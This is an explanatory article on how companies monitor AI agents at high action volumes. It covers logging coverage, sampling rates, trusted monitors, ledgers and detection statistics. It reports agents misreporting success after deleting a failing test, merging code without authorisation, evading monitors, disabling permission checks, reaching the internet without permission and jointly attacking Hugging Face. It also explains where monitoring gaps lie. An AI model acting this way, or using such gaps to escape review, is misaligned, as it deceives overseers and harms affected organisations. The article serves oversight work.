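# Monitoring AI agents at high action volumes: sampling, trusted monitors and after-the-fact review

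## Why people cannot read everything agents do

Monitoring an AI agent means recording what it does and checking that record for signs of harm. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions with tools, such as running commands, editing files, searching the web or sending messages. A person can read a chatbot's answer before deciding what to do next, but an agent acts directly and often changes many things before anyone looks. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that tools for acting directly (editing files, running code, executing financial transactions) rose from 27% of the tools agents use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Companies that run agents in large numbers now monitor them with automatic logs, random samples, other AI models that pick out suspicious steps, and a small amount of human reading.

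### One coding task

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a real case in which a coding agent was updating a project's integration tests, which are small programs that check whether the parts of a piece of software work together. The project was dropping a feature, so the agent had to convert the tests that relied on it. One test kept failing, and the agent deleted it. The agent noted the deletion in the reasoning text before its final message, but the final message listed the integration tests as converted, with a green tick.

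Each step the agent took with a tool, such as opening a file, changing a line or running the tests, is an action. Deleting the failing test was also an action, and it looks unremarkable on its own because programmers often delete tests. The agent's trajectory is the full record of what it saw, reasoned and did during the run. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before it acts or answers. Someone who had only the final message would have believed that the conversion was complete, and would have needed the trajectory to find the missing test.

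Agent trajectories are long. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Each prompt from a person led to around 10 actions on average, sometimes more than 100, and about 2,400 words of output. A typical session had about four prompts, so it contained roughly 40 actions and nearly 10,000 words, not counting the contents of the files the agent opened.

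Checking every action would take the person who set the task much of the time that delegating saves. In the same sessions, people made 70% of the planning decisions but only about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). When Claude also did most of the planning, it took about 16 actions per prompt. These figures don't prove that people don't look at the steps they leave to the agent. The study also leaves out sessions with nobody at the keyboard, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity.

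### The arithmetic of reading

In September 2026 Anthropic gave an unusually concrete picture of its own use of agents, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

Suppose that each agent takes one action a minute, day and night, and that a person needs 30 seconds to read and judge one action. Both rates are assumptions, picked because they are easy to work with. Then:

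- 30,000 agents × 60 actions an hour × 24 hours = 43.2 million actions a day
- 2 actions a minute × 60 minutes × 8 hours = 960 actions per reader per day
- 43.2 million ÷ 960 = 45,000 readers

Anthropic's own count roughly supports the first assumption. At 43.2 million a day, the agents would take about 1.34 billion actions in a 31-day month. According to Mint, the company's monitors analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions in August. If the true figure were exactly 1 billion, each agent would be taking three actions every four minutes, and the company would need about 33,600 readers. The comparison is rough because what Anthropic counts as a "decision" may not correspond to exactly one action.

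The estimate of 30 seconds per action is less certain. Many actions take less time to review, and at five seconds each the company would need 7,500 readers. Others take much longer. To judge the deleted test, a reader has to know the task, why the test failed and whether the agent later reported the deletion, and the action itself shows none of this. The 45,000 readers would also have to work without breaks or weekends. On a five-day week, the company would need 63,000 readers for one platform.

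Hiring more people would not solve this for long, because the volume is growing. GitHub, where much of the world's software is built, handled about 1 billion commits (saved bundles of code changes) in all of 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that it was handling 275 million a week by mid-2026. People wrote many of those commits, so the figure doesn't measure agent activity alone. But the same article describes human code review as the constraint on work inside Anthropic, and reviewers look only at finished changes, not at most of the steps that led to them.

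Developers can reduce the harm that monitors have to look for by restricting what agents can do, for instance by confining them to a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). Srikumar and Nguyen agree that such limits matter but argue that they cannot replace monitoring, because they work only against failures that someone predicted, and monitoring is there to catch the rest. The coding example seems to support them, since the agent's job was to edit test files and it needed the same access that let it delete one. An agent that can do useful work can generally also do some damage with the same permissions.

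Machines therefore do most of the reading. At Anthropic, an automatic check screens every action on the platform before it runs, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* also reports this rate. On a billion decisions, that is about 21,000 blocks in the month, or just under 700 a day. At 30 seconds each, one person could read a day's blocks in under six hours, while reading every decision would take tens of thousands of people. One reader is enough only if the filter picks out the right actions.

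### The path of one action

Imagine that the agent had deleted its test inside a company with a complete monitoring system.

The software around the agent would log the action's command, file, time and result, and ideally the chain of thought that came before it. Coverage is the share of agent activity that can reach a monitor, which excludes anything an agent does on a machine that sends no logs. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank that uses agents to take on new clients. Keeping every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive for the bank, and the records are held by several companies that don't share them.

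Next, the system selects some or all of the covered activity for checking. The share it selects is the sampling rate, which can be 100% for a check that uses few resources and far lower for one that uses many. OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that its first screen has cleared to a further review, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

The action then goes to a monitor, a separate model or program that reads actions or trajectories and scores how suspicious they are. A very simple monitor might give a high score to any deletion inside a folder of tests. One built on a language model could compare the deletion with the task and the agent's final message, and detect a mismatch. When the score passes a threshold, the monitor flags the case for further review.

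Anyone who uses one AI model to watch another needs a reason to rely on the watcher. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally, and that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. monika_j and Hobbhahn want independent evaluators to test separately whether monitors are in place everywhere, whether the monitors would detect an agent operating outside its developer's control, and whether the monitors themselves can be trusted. Researchers call a model trusted if they judge it unlikely to work against its overseers, usually because it is too weak to do so effectively.

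The timing of the check also matters. A blocking check, or synchronous monitoring, must finish before the action runs, so it could have stopped the agent from deleting the test. After-the-fact review, also called asynchronous or offline monitoring, happens once the action has run. It cannot prevent that action, but it can cover more of the trajectory, including the misleading final message that the agent wrote after deleting the test. Anthropic uses both. Its offline system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach people, Mint reports. If a person spent ten minutes on each of the 100,000, the company would need over 400 full-time reviewers, which partly explains the extra automated step. People see only those 50 or so cases through this channel in a week when the agents make more than 200 million decisions.

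A reviewer who receives the deleted test has to work out what happened and choose a response. They might dismiss the flag, restore the test, stop the agent, withdraw some of its access, or search other trajectories for the same behaviour. How much harm the response can prevent depends largely on the detection lag, the time between a harmful action and its discovery. Srikumar and Nguyen report that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a much faster response. When an OpenAI model reached the live internet without permission during a training run in September, a monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, while the run was still going and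 could be stopped.

Companies arrange these stages differently. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer chain, with several automated layers before humans respond. In any arrangement, if an action drops out early, for example because it wasn't logged, even a careful reviewer at the end can't catch it.

### Mistakes, overstepped permissions and sabotage

Monitors have to look for several kinds of trouble, and the kinds differ in how much they show.

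Mistakes are the most common kind of failure. An agent might misread an instruction, change the wrong file or expose data to people who shouldn't see it. The agent has no reason to hide a mistake, so there tends to be visible evidence, such as an error message, a failed test or a user complaint.

An agent can also do something it has no permission to do, even when it is trying to complete its task. Zhang found agents that merged code into a project's main version without authorisation, and agents that falsely claimed a reviewing agent had approved their work. Outsiders can also cause such actions. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a 2025 incident in which hidden text on a webpage directed Comet, Perplexity's agent, to a user's banking site to extract login details. To spot such actions, a monitor needs to know what the agent was allowed to do, which the action alone often won't reveal.

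In deliberate sabotage, an agent works against the people it is supposed to serve and tries to keep them from noticing. This is the hardest case for a monitor. A saboteur would choose harmful actions that resemble normal work, so the features that give away a mistake may be missing. It may also spread the harm over several agents, or over many steps that are each harmless alone. According to Mint, Anthropic designed its monitoring to catch behaviour that develops gradually across multiple agents as well as immediate threats. Unlike ordinary errors, sabotage can also be aimed at weak checks, because a capable saboteur could learn where they are. A monitor that does well on mistakes may therefore do much worse on sabotage.

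The deleted test shows that an action alone may not reveal why an agent took it. An agent might delete a test because it thought the test was obsolete, because it wanted to finish and ignored the limits of its task, or because the test would have exposed a flaw it had planted. The deletion looks the same whatever the reason. In the real case, the chain of thought suggested a mundane reason, that the test was failing and the agent treated the rest of the work as good enough. An agent attempting sabotage might not write down its reasons.

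Zhang examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2% of them and severe cases of monitor evasion in around 2%, or roughly 170 sessions for each. These cases suggest that agents sometimes hide things in everyday work. Some agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable a test and then quietly did so. Calling this sabotage would be a stretch, because an agent can cut a corner and keep quiet about it without any plan against the user. The 2% figures don't measure how often agents commit sabotage in the full sense.

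### Measuring a monitor

The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful before any monitoring. It depends heavily on what counts as harmful. It was about 2% for misrepresented success in Zhang's sessions, and is presumably far lower for sabotage. We also can't determine the base rate from a monitor's output. Anthropic's figure of one block in 47,000 may include harmless actions and leaves out any harmful ones the monitor missed.

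Three other rates describe how a monitor performs. In an invented set of 1,000 trajectories, 20 are harmful. The monitor flags 40 trajectories, 15 harmful and 25 harmless.

| Term | Meaning | In the invented set |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all cases that are harmful | 20 of 1,000, or 2% |
| Catch rate (true positive rate) | Share of harmful cases that the monitor flags | 15 of 20, or 75% |
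| False alarm rate (false positive rate) | Share of harmless cases that the monitor flags | 25 of 980, or about 2.6% |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are in fact harmful | 15 of 40, or 37.5% |

Companies may report measures other than the catch rate. Anthropic describes its oversight by coverage, latency (delay) and escalation rate (how often the system passes cases on for closer attention), according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). All three can look good while the catch rate is poor, because they can be measured without knowing how many harmful cases there were.

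That number is known for the invented set because it was chosen when the set was made, but nobody knows it for real traffic, where the harmful cases that a monitor misses look just like harmless ones. Developers therefore run seeded tests, in which they put a harmful transcript they have constructed through the monitoring system and see whether the system catches it. A control evaluation is broader and tests how much deliberate sabotage a whole set of safeguards would catch.

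## What is recorded, and what never reaches a monitor

The invented set of 1,000 trajectories included all 20 harmful runs, but nobody can guarantee that a real company's logs will include every harmful run. Even a very good monitor will miss harm if the agent runs on a machine that sends no logs, or if the log lacks the one detail that would have shown the harm.

### The contents of a usable record

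To judge the deleted test, a reviewer needs the person's request and any standing rules about what the agent may touch. Without these, a forbidden deletion looks the same as a permitted one. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of condensing an agent's record, including a script that listed each tool call with its addresses, amounts and file names but left out the user's messages. A model then used these lists to look for runs in which the agent had emailed someone the user never mentioned. Its AUC, the chance that a run with such an email gets a higher suspicion score than a run without one, was 0.48, and guessing gives 0.5. With a prose account by a model that had read the whole run, including the user's messages, the AUC was 0.84.

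The record must also include every tool call with its arguments, the details the agent passes to the tool. A line showing that the agent sent an email is of little use without the recipient. The record must include what each tool returned as well. In the same researchers' tests on agents that operate a computer, file contents and command outputs made up most of the log and contained much of the evidence of sabotage. A reviewer also has to know whether the action succeeded and what it changed, since a failed purchase spends no money.

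The chain of thought can supply the reason for an action, as it did for the deleted test, but training can spoil it more easily than any other part of the record. If a model's rewards depend on its reasoning text, it may learn to write reasoning that looks good to whoever grades it. Anthropic acknowledges in its August 2026 Risk Report, quoted at length in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), that this text accidentally influenced rewards in 5.1% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes and in smaller shares for several other models. The reasoning still helps a reviewer, who also needs the actions to check it against.

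Finally, the record has to show which agent acted, which person or program started it, and what permissions it had. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* describes service accounts, which do a single job such as sorting support tickets and have no human identity attached. If the log contains only the name of such an account, a reviewer who finds something odd may not know whom to ask. Even when a person is present, the log can mix up their actions with the agent's. Nagarajan and colleagues included telephone-support cases in which the customer also used tools, and summaries that left out who had done what caused most of the false alarms on one rule about roaming settings.

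### What keeping the record costs

Text is cheap to store and expensive to read. Suppose that each action adds 1,000 tokens to the record (a token is a fragment of a word, about four characters long), that storage costs 2.5 cents per gigabyte a month, and that a model can read a million tokens for $1. These are round numbers, not anybody's actual prices. For the billion or so decisions that Anthropic's monitors analysed in August:

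- 1 billion actions × 1,000 tokens × 4 bytes = 4,000 gigabytes, or $100 a month to store
- 1 billion actions × 1,000 tokens = 1 trillion tokens, or $1 million to read once

The storage bill depends on whether the company saves only the new text or every call in full. Language models keep no memory between calls, so the software around an agent typically resends the history at every step. A run of 40 actions produces 40,000 tokens of new text, but a log of every full call would hold 1,000 + 2,000 + ... + 40,000 = 820,000 tokens. Storing about 20 times as much text would bring the monthly bill to roughly $2,000, which is still tiny compared with the cost of reading.

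Disk space alone probably isn't the main reason Srikumar and Nguyen's bank would find it too expensive to keep everything. Somebody also has to gather the records from several companies, put them in one format, protect them and search them. Protection matters because agents' logs contain whatever the agents handled, including customers' personal data.

Some customers would rather their supplier kept no data. Anthropic is moving towards 30-day data retention for its most capable models, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and customers with zero-retention arrangements would have to give them up. A retention period also limits how far back any later investigation can look. If a company keeps logs for 30 days and discovers a problem 45 days after it began, the logs from the first 15 days are gone.

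### Coverage sets a ceiling

Suppose that 60% of harmful actions reach a monitor and that the monitor flags 80% of the harmful actions it reads. The system then catches 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of harmful actions. Improving the monitor's detection rate to 90% raises this to 54%, and a perfect monitor would raise it to only 60%. With the original monitor, extending coverage to 90% of harmful actions raises it to 72%.

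The 60% here is a share of *harmful* actions, which may differ a lot from the share of all activity. A company could cover 95% of what its agents do and still miss half the harm, if half the harm happens in the other 5%. This is quite plausible, because the uncovered part is likely to include old scripts, unusual experiments and staff with special exemptions, where other safeguards may be missing too. Seeded tests may not reveal the problem, because a tester who gives the monitor a constructed transcript has already placed it in the covered part.

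According to ai.rud.is, roughly half of the tokens from Anthropic's common agent software at some point reach the monitor that reads both an agent's input and its output. The company samples different kinds of traffic at different rates, which partly explains this figure. It also excludes certain non-coding uses from monitoring altogether, though it logs most of them. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict some of the gaps in coverage, which would matter more for sabotage than for mistakes.

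A company can still review activity later that it never monitored, as long as it logged that activity.

In the extreme case, a set of agents runs on its own without any person's knowledge or permission. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, calls this a rogue deployment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses this risk inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR non-public information about how they use and monitor AI. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. Each company could redact or anonymise non-public information about itself, and could have withdrawn silently before approving that information for release. The public therefore still depends heavily on developers' willingness to describe their own gaps,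 as Anthropic did in some detail in August.

### Eleven months without classifier logs

Anthropic uses blocking classifiers, models that screen conversations and stop those that might help someone build a biological weapon. The first models with this protection came out in May 2025, but until April 2026 no classifier screened conversations on the platforms where outside contractors talk to the company's models and rate the answers. The unscreened conversations involved about 50,000 people and around 133 million exchanges, according to Risk Report figures cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

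The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged. If only the blocking had failed, the fault might have shown up as many flagged conversations that had gone through. With both off, there were no flags to review, so the platform looked as if it had no misuse.

Anthropic had kept the transcripts, so it could search them later. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent during those months, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them. Another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful answers so that the company can fix the weakness. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 random red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations had possible harmful uses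 as well as legitimate ones.

This is fairly reassuring about what happened, but it depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 missed, and the review came too late to block anything. The 378 red-teaming transcripts suggest a way the company might have noticed the problem sooner. People on these platforms were deliberately asking for dangerous material, so working classifiers should have flagged at least some conversations every month. A simple count of flags by platform would presumably have shown zero every month, a sign that the classifiers weren't working.

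Anthropic had published a risk report in February 2026, while the gap was still open, without considering these platforms as a source of risk. It has since changed the report's verdict from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web, it also writes that the discovery points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This seems right, since the gap had lasted almost a year before anyone found it.

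### Agents outside the record

In the Risk Report's other case, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster (a group of linked computers) with very sensitive resources. The company neither logged this employee's AI use nor covered it with offline monitoring. Some old instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks turned off, and monitoring didn't cover these either. One of them deleted a large number of other people's jobs (programs running or waiting to run on the cluster).

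Anthropic found the agents because people noticed the missing jobs. The company thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but as ai.rud.is points out, it can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record. The chain of thought at least suggested a reason for the deleted test, but here nobody can tell whether this was a clumsy clean-up or something worse. Even a much better monitor would not help.

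The case also shows why companies have a biased picture of their own monitoring gaps. Deleting many jobs is easy to notice. If the agent had copied a file or made a small change to somebody's code, nobody would have had a reason to look. The incidents that companies discover in unmonitored areas will therefore tend to be those with obvious damage, and companies can infer little from them about how often less noticeable incidents happen there.

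The first agent was not logged, and neither were the agents it started. A company that keeps a list of monitored employees or programs has to decide whether to monitor anything new that they launch. The safer default is to log every new agent unless somebody has approved an exception, because a forgotten instruction then can't leave an agent unlogged.

Anthropic now has blocking controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the permission checks. At the time of the Risk Report, its offline monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from the end of August, Anthropic reports that it has extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, leaving some uncovered. It also reports that it is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running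 agents with weaker safeguards.

### Finding the right transcripts afterwards

Logs can be hard to use even when they exist. In July 2026 Anthropic searched its old cybersecurity tests for cases where Claude had reached the live internet and acted against real organisations. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and on 30 July it described three incidents. In August, while preparing transcripts to share with METR, it discovered another set in which Claude had also had access. Anthropic found a fourth incident there, from January 2026, and widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as in the first scan.

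The company had stored the January transcripts for about seven months, but it had no reliable list of which runs could reach the internet. A field for this in each record would have made the first search much easier, provided that it showed the connections the agent actually made rather than somebody's mistaken belief about how they had set up the test.

In a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office noted that the company began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The review started because of that disclosure, not because a monitor had raised an alarm. The office also argued that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That may be too strong, since we can't know what a later check would have found.

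### Actions, trajectories, accounts and fleets

Even with complete logs, somebody has to decide how much of them a monitor reads at once. Suppose a company forbids its agents to spend more than $100 in total without approval, and an agent buys two items at $60 each. A monitor that reads one action at a time finds nothing wrong with either purchase, but a monitor that reads the whole trajectory can detect that the $120 total exceeds the limit.

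Now suppose an agent spends $80 on Monday and another run under the same account spends $80 on Tuesday. Each trajectory is within the limit, and the $160 total appears only in the account's history. If ten agents on ten accounts each pay $80 to the same seller, a reviewer has to look across the whole fleet (all the agents the company runs) to see the $800 total.

Anthropic's reason for keeping data longer is that hacking campaigns and weapons projects can consist of requests that look harmless one at a time. According to ai.rud.is, the company has also seen attackers use a stolen account or access key against the customer who owned it, and it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. Grouping requests by account is still imperfect, because one person can open several accounts and one service account can mix the work of many unrelated agents.

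When a monitor reads more, the harmful part becomes a smaller share of the text, and the monitor can do worse. Nagarajan and colleagues gave a model a short account of each run and asked it to apply rules that combined several facts, such as an email's recipient and the names in the user's request. It scored 0.777. When they added the full log of actions and results to the same account, the score fell to 0.691. A fleet-wide view would have this problem on a much larger scale, so somebody generally has to choose which facts to compare instead of combining everybody's full logs.

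### Joining logs across agents: the Hugging Face incident

The clearest example of fleet-level harm is the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation in which its agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

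The attack ran from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found that its own agents had likely carried it out during an evaluation, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

On average, each agent accounts for fewer than 60 of the 70,000 messages and files. A reviewer who opened one trajectory might have found an agent behaving strangely, and could reasonably have stopped that run. But the reviewer would have needed to compare records across runs to learn that hundreds of other agents were involved.

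Investigators join logs by matching entries on fields they share. Each line needs the agent's identity, the run or evaluation it belongs to, the exact time, and whatever the agent read from or wrote to. Investigators normally sort these lines by agent, which gives one trajectory after another. Sorting them by the place that was read or written instead shows how many agents used each place. For agents that are supposed to be isolated, that number should be one, except for a few services that the evaluation provides. A short program can count this without judging anyone's intentions.

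It is less clear whether such a count would have stopped this attack. The count requires logs from outside the agents' own environment, and someone would have had to think of the check beforehand. It would also work less well in ordinary use, where thousands of agents legitimately share the same code and documents, so a large count alone isn't evidence of an attack. A monitor would then have to look for something more specific, such as many agents making the same unusual change within an hour.

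### Ledgers: reading once and checking many times

After an incident, a company often has new questions about old records, such as which agents emailed an outside address or spent more than they should have. If a monitor has to reread every trajectory to answer each question, the amount of reading grows with the number of questions. Nagarajan and colleagues propose that a model read each trajectory once and write a short factual summary, called a ledger, for later checks to use.

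A *writer* model first reads the trajectory without knowing what rules will come up later, and records what the agent did in a ledger, without giving a verdict. When a rule arrives, a *reader* model gets the rule and the ledger, but not the original trajectory, and returns a verdict with a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The researchers tried two kinds of ledger. One had seven fixed sections, including the actions taken, the things they affected and the user's limits. The other was a chronological account in prose, with a target length of about 1,100 tokens. The same fairly small model (Gemma 4, with 12 billion parameters) was both writer and reader.

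The test used 900 trajectories from three collections. One collection consists of office tasks, and in half of the 300 runs taken from it, the agent had also completed a hidden harmful task. The other two consist of customer-service tasks. The rules ranged from bans on a single action, such as making a purchase, to rules that depended on several facts at once. Scripts determined the correct answers from the tool results, so the scoring did not rely on a model's judgment.

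On four of the eight sets of rules, the small model was significantly more accurate with the prose ledger than when it read full trajectories. The researchers detected no difference on the other four. On the office rules that combined several facts, its AUC with the ledger was 0.777, compared with 0.706 when it read the full text and 0.713 for a model more than twice its size. With false alarms at no more than 10%, the small model with the ledger caught 60% of these violations and the larger model caught 45%. Most of the small model's AUC gain over reading the full text came from a single rule, the one about emailing people the user hadn't mentioned, so other rules may not show the same gain.

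The saving depends on how many questions come up. For the office tasks, the token counts work out roughly as follows:

- writing a ledger: 31,900 tokens, once
- checking one rule against the ledger: 2,100 tokens
- checking one rule against the full trajectory: 30,100 tokens

Using a ledger takes fewer tokens than rereading once there are at least two rules, since the break-even point is 31,900 ÷ (30,100 − 2,100), or about 1.14. Eight rules take 48,700 tokens with a ledger and 240,800 without. If Anthropic's 481 million transcripts were all of this length, a new question would take about 14 trillion tokens by rereading and 1 trillion from ledgers, but writing the ledgers beforehand would have taken another 15 trillion. The advantage mostly disappears when all the rules are known at the start. When the researchers put ten rules into a single call, rereading reached similar accuracy with a similar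 number of tokens.

A ledger can also lose details that someone needs later. In one example, a ledger with fixed sections combined ten purchases into one line and dropped the amount that a spending rule depended on. The researchers checked 611 successful actions that involved a recipient, an amount or a file. Prose ledgers kept that detail next to the action 71% of the time, compared with 30% for fixed-section ledgers from the same model. In the remaining cases, the detail was either missing or separated from its action.

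Ledgers did clearly worse than full trajectories on agents that operate a computer. The prose version of the ledger scored 0.770 at detecting sabotage, while the full trajectory scored 0.896, because much of the evidence was in long files and command outputs that don't fit in a short summary. Ledgers also did worse on rules about what a message said, such as whether an email gave away private information. When a log already includes the details of each tool call, a plain script that lists them can beat a ledger on rules about single actions, and it costs less.

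The writer of a ledger has to guess what will matter before anyone knows the question. In the January incident, a ledger would have helped only if it had included the internet connection. Nagarajan and colleagues didn't test agents that try to make the writer leave something out, which matters most for sabotage. They recommend that organisations also keep the raw trajectories, and that a person read the original trajectory before making any serious decision.

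## Random and risk-weighted sampling

A company with good records still has to decide how many of them to check. At 1,000 tokens per action and $1 per million tokens, reading a billion agent actions costs $1 million, while reading a random 0.2% of them costs $2,000. Companies therefore sample at least some of their traffic.

In the August 2026 Risk Report, as quoted by thezvi, Anthropic's sampling rates for different kinds of internal traffic ranged from every completion (one response from the model) down to 0.02%, or one in 5,000. Anthropic has extended its offline monitoring since then, so the current rates may be higher. One of the rates in between, 0.2%, is convenient for working out what sampling can find.

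### The chance of catching at least one case

Suppose a company picks trajectories at random, each with probability r, and that k of the trajectories are harmful.

- The sample misses one particular harmful trajectory with probability 1 − r.
- It misses all k of them with probability (1 − r)^k, provided that each pick is independent of the others.
- It therefore includes at least one with probability 1 − (1 − r)^k.

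At r = 0.2%, a single harmful trajectory has a 0.2% chance of being sampled. With k harmful trajectories, the chance of sampling at least one is 1 − 0.998^k. This chance reaches 50% at 347 trajectories (ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.998, rounded up) and 95% at 1,497.

| Sampling rate | Cases needed for a 50% chance of picking at least one | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 11 |
| 5% | 14 | 59 |
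| 0.2% | 347 | 1,497 |
| 0.02% | 3,466 | 14,978 |

Low sampling rates are enough to find common problems. Zhang found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of coding sessions, so 100,000 similar sessions would contain about 2,000 cases. A 0.2% sample would include four of them on average and would have a 98% chance of including at least one. But if an agent leaks a customer database in only one of those sessions, the same sample would have a 99.8% chance of missing it.

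These figures also assume that the monitor flags every harmful trajectory it reads. If it flags only 80% of them, the effective rate falls from 0.2% to 0.16%, and 1,871 cases are needed for a 95% chance of at least one flag.

Sampling may have contributed to the late discovery of the 2026 cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic cited such incidents when it raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (roughly, models that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". By one commentator's reading, on ai.rud.is, all the incidents behind the change happened in traffic that Anthropic sampled at 0.2%. In its post of 31 August, Anthropic confirms only that it generally checked evaluations by running automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards, and it gives no rate. The figure also can't easily apply to every incident. The commentator says the immediate cause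 was a test that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran itself, and it isn't obvious why Anthropic's sampling of internal traffic would have covered that test.

Anthropic says the four incidents it found in its own records consisted of seven runs in total. If the 0.2% figure is right for those incidents, the chance of picking at least one of the seven by sampling whole runs at that rate was 1 − 0.998^7, or about 1.4%.

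Sampling single completions instead of whole runs makes the company much more likely to see part of a given run, but improves its chance of noticing a problem by less. These runs were long, with 10 to 34 hours of active work each. A 0.2% sample would include about four completions from a run of 2,000, with a 98% chance of at least one. But each run was a hacking exercise, so a reviewer would expect to see hacking. In the January incident, only about 1% of the model's reasoning blocks raised the possibility that its target was unrelated to the exercise, so four random blocks would have about a 4% chance of including one of these.

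### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a team reads 3,000 random trajectories and finds no harm. If a share p of all trajectories were harmful, the chance of drawing 3,000 harmless ones would be (1 − p)^3,000, which is about 5% at p = 0.1%. A true rate well above 0.1% would therefore be surprising, but the team can't rule out a rate of 0.1% or lower.

If n random cases show no harm, the upper limit on the harmful share is about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) explained the rule to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, which discusses the risk of a treatment that harmed nobody in a small trial.

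If the company's agents produced 10 million trajectories, 0.1% of them is 10,000. There may well be no harmful trajectories, but the team can't use the clean sample to distinguish that case from one with 10,000. To bring the limit down to ten cases in 10 million, the team would need to read about 3 million trajectories and find all of them harmless. If readers recognise only half of the harmful trajectories they see, each of these limits doubles.

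In the review of Anthropic's contractor platforms reported by The Next Web, staff read a random 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts and found nothing clearly concerning. With a sample of 30, the upper limit on the share that were concerning is 10%, so up to 38 of the 378 could still have been concerning (or about 34, after correcting for the sample's size relative to the total). That is perhaps tolerable for transcripts in which people were supposed to ask for dangerous material.

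Reading a random sample of the conversations that Claude Sonnet 5 did not flag in that review could also put an upper limit on how many harmful ones it missed. But even if 3,000 random exchanges out of the 133 million were all harmless, the upper limit under the rule of three would still be about 133,000 harmful exchanges.

### Reading risky actions more often

A company usually knows something about which actions could do damage. Sending a payment, for example, deserves more attention than opening a help page. Anthropic generally used higher sampling rates for its common coding agents and for tool calls that might have a real effect.

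Take an invented company with a million actions and enough money to check 10,000. It classes 10,000 of the actions as risky, and 1% of these are harmful, which makes 100 cases. Of the other 990,000, only 0.01% are harmful, but this makes another 99. The company can divide its checks in several ways:

| Division of the 10,000 checks | Rate for risky actions | Rate for ordinary actions | Harmful actions in the sample, on average | Typical error in the estimated total of 199 |
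|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate everywhere | 1% | 1% | 2 | 140 |
| Half on each group | 50% | 0.5% | 50 | 140 |
| Most accurate total | 9.1% | 0.9% | 10 | 108 |
| All on risky actions | 100% | 0% | 100 | No estimate possible |

Putting half of the checks on the risky group finds about 25 times as many harmful actions as sampling uniformly and estimates the total no less accurately, so uniform sampling is hard to defend here. It's less clear how heavily to favor the risky group. A company that only wants to stop as much harm as possible would use all its checks on risky actions and never learn about the 99 harmful actions elsewhere. A company that mainly wants to know how much harm there is should sample risky actions about ten times as often as ordinary ones, although they are 100 times as likely to be harmful.

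All of this assumes the company has sorted its actions sensibly, but many companies would have classed the deletion of the failing test as ordinary work.

When investigators know exactly what they are looking for, targeting can beat random sampling by a wide margin. Anthropic's search of roughly 481 million transcripts began with a simple scan for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. Claude then read the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, under 2% of the total. The search found all four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. A random sample would have needed to cover 9.4% of the transcripts, or about 45 million, for even a 50% chance of including one of the seven runs involved. But a scan for web addresses would miss an agent that copies a file inside the company's own network, while a random sample would have some chance of including it.

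### From finds to totals

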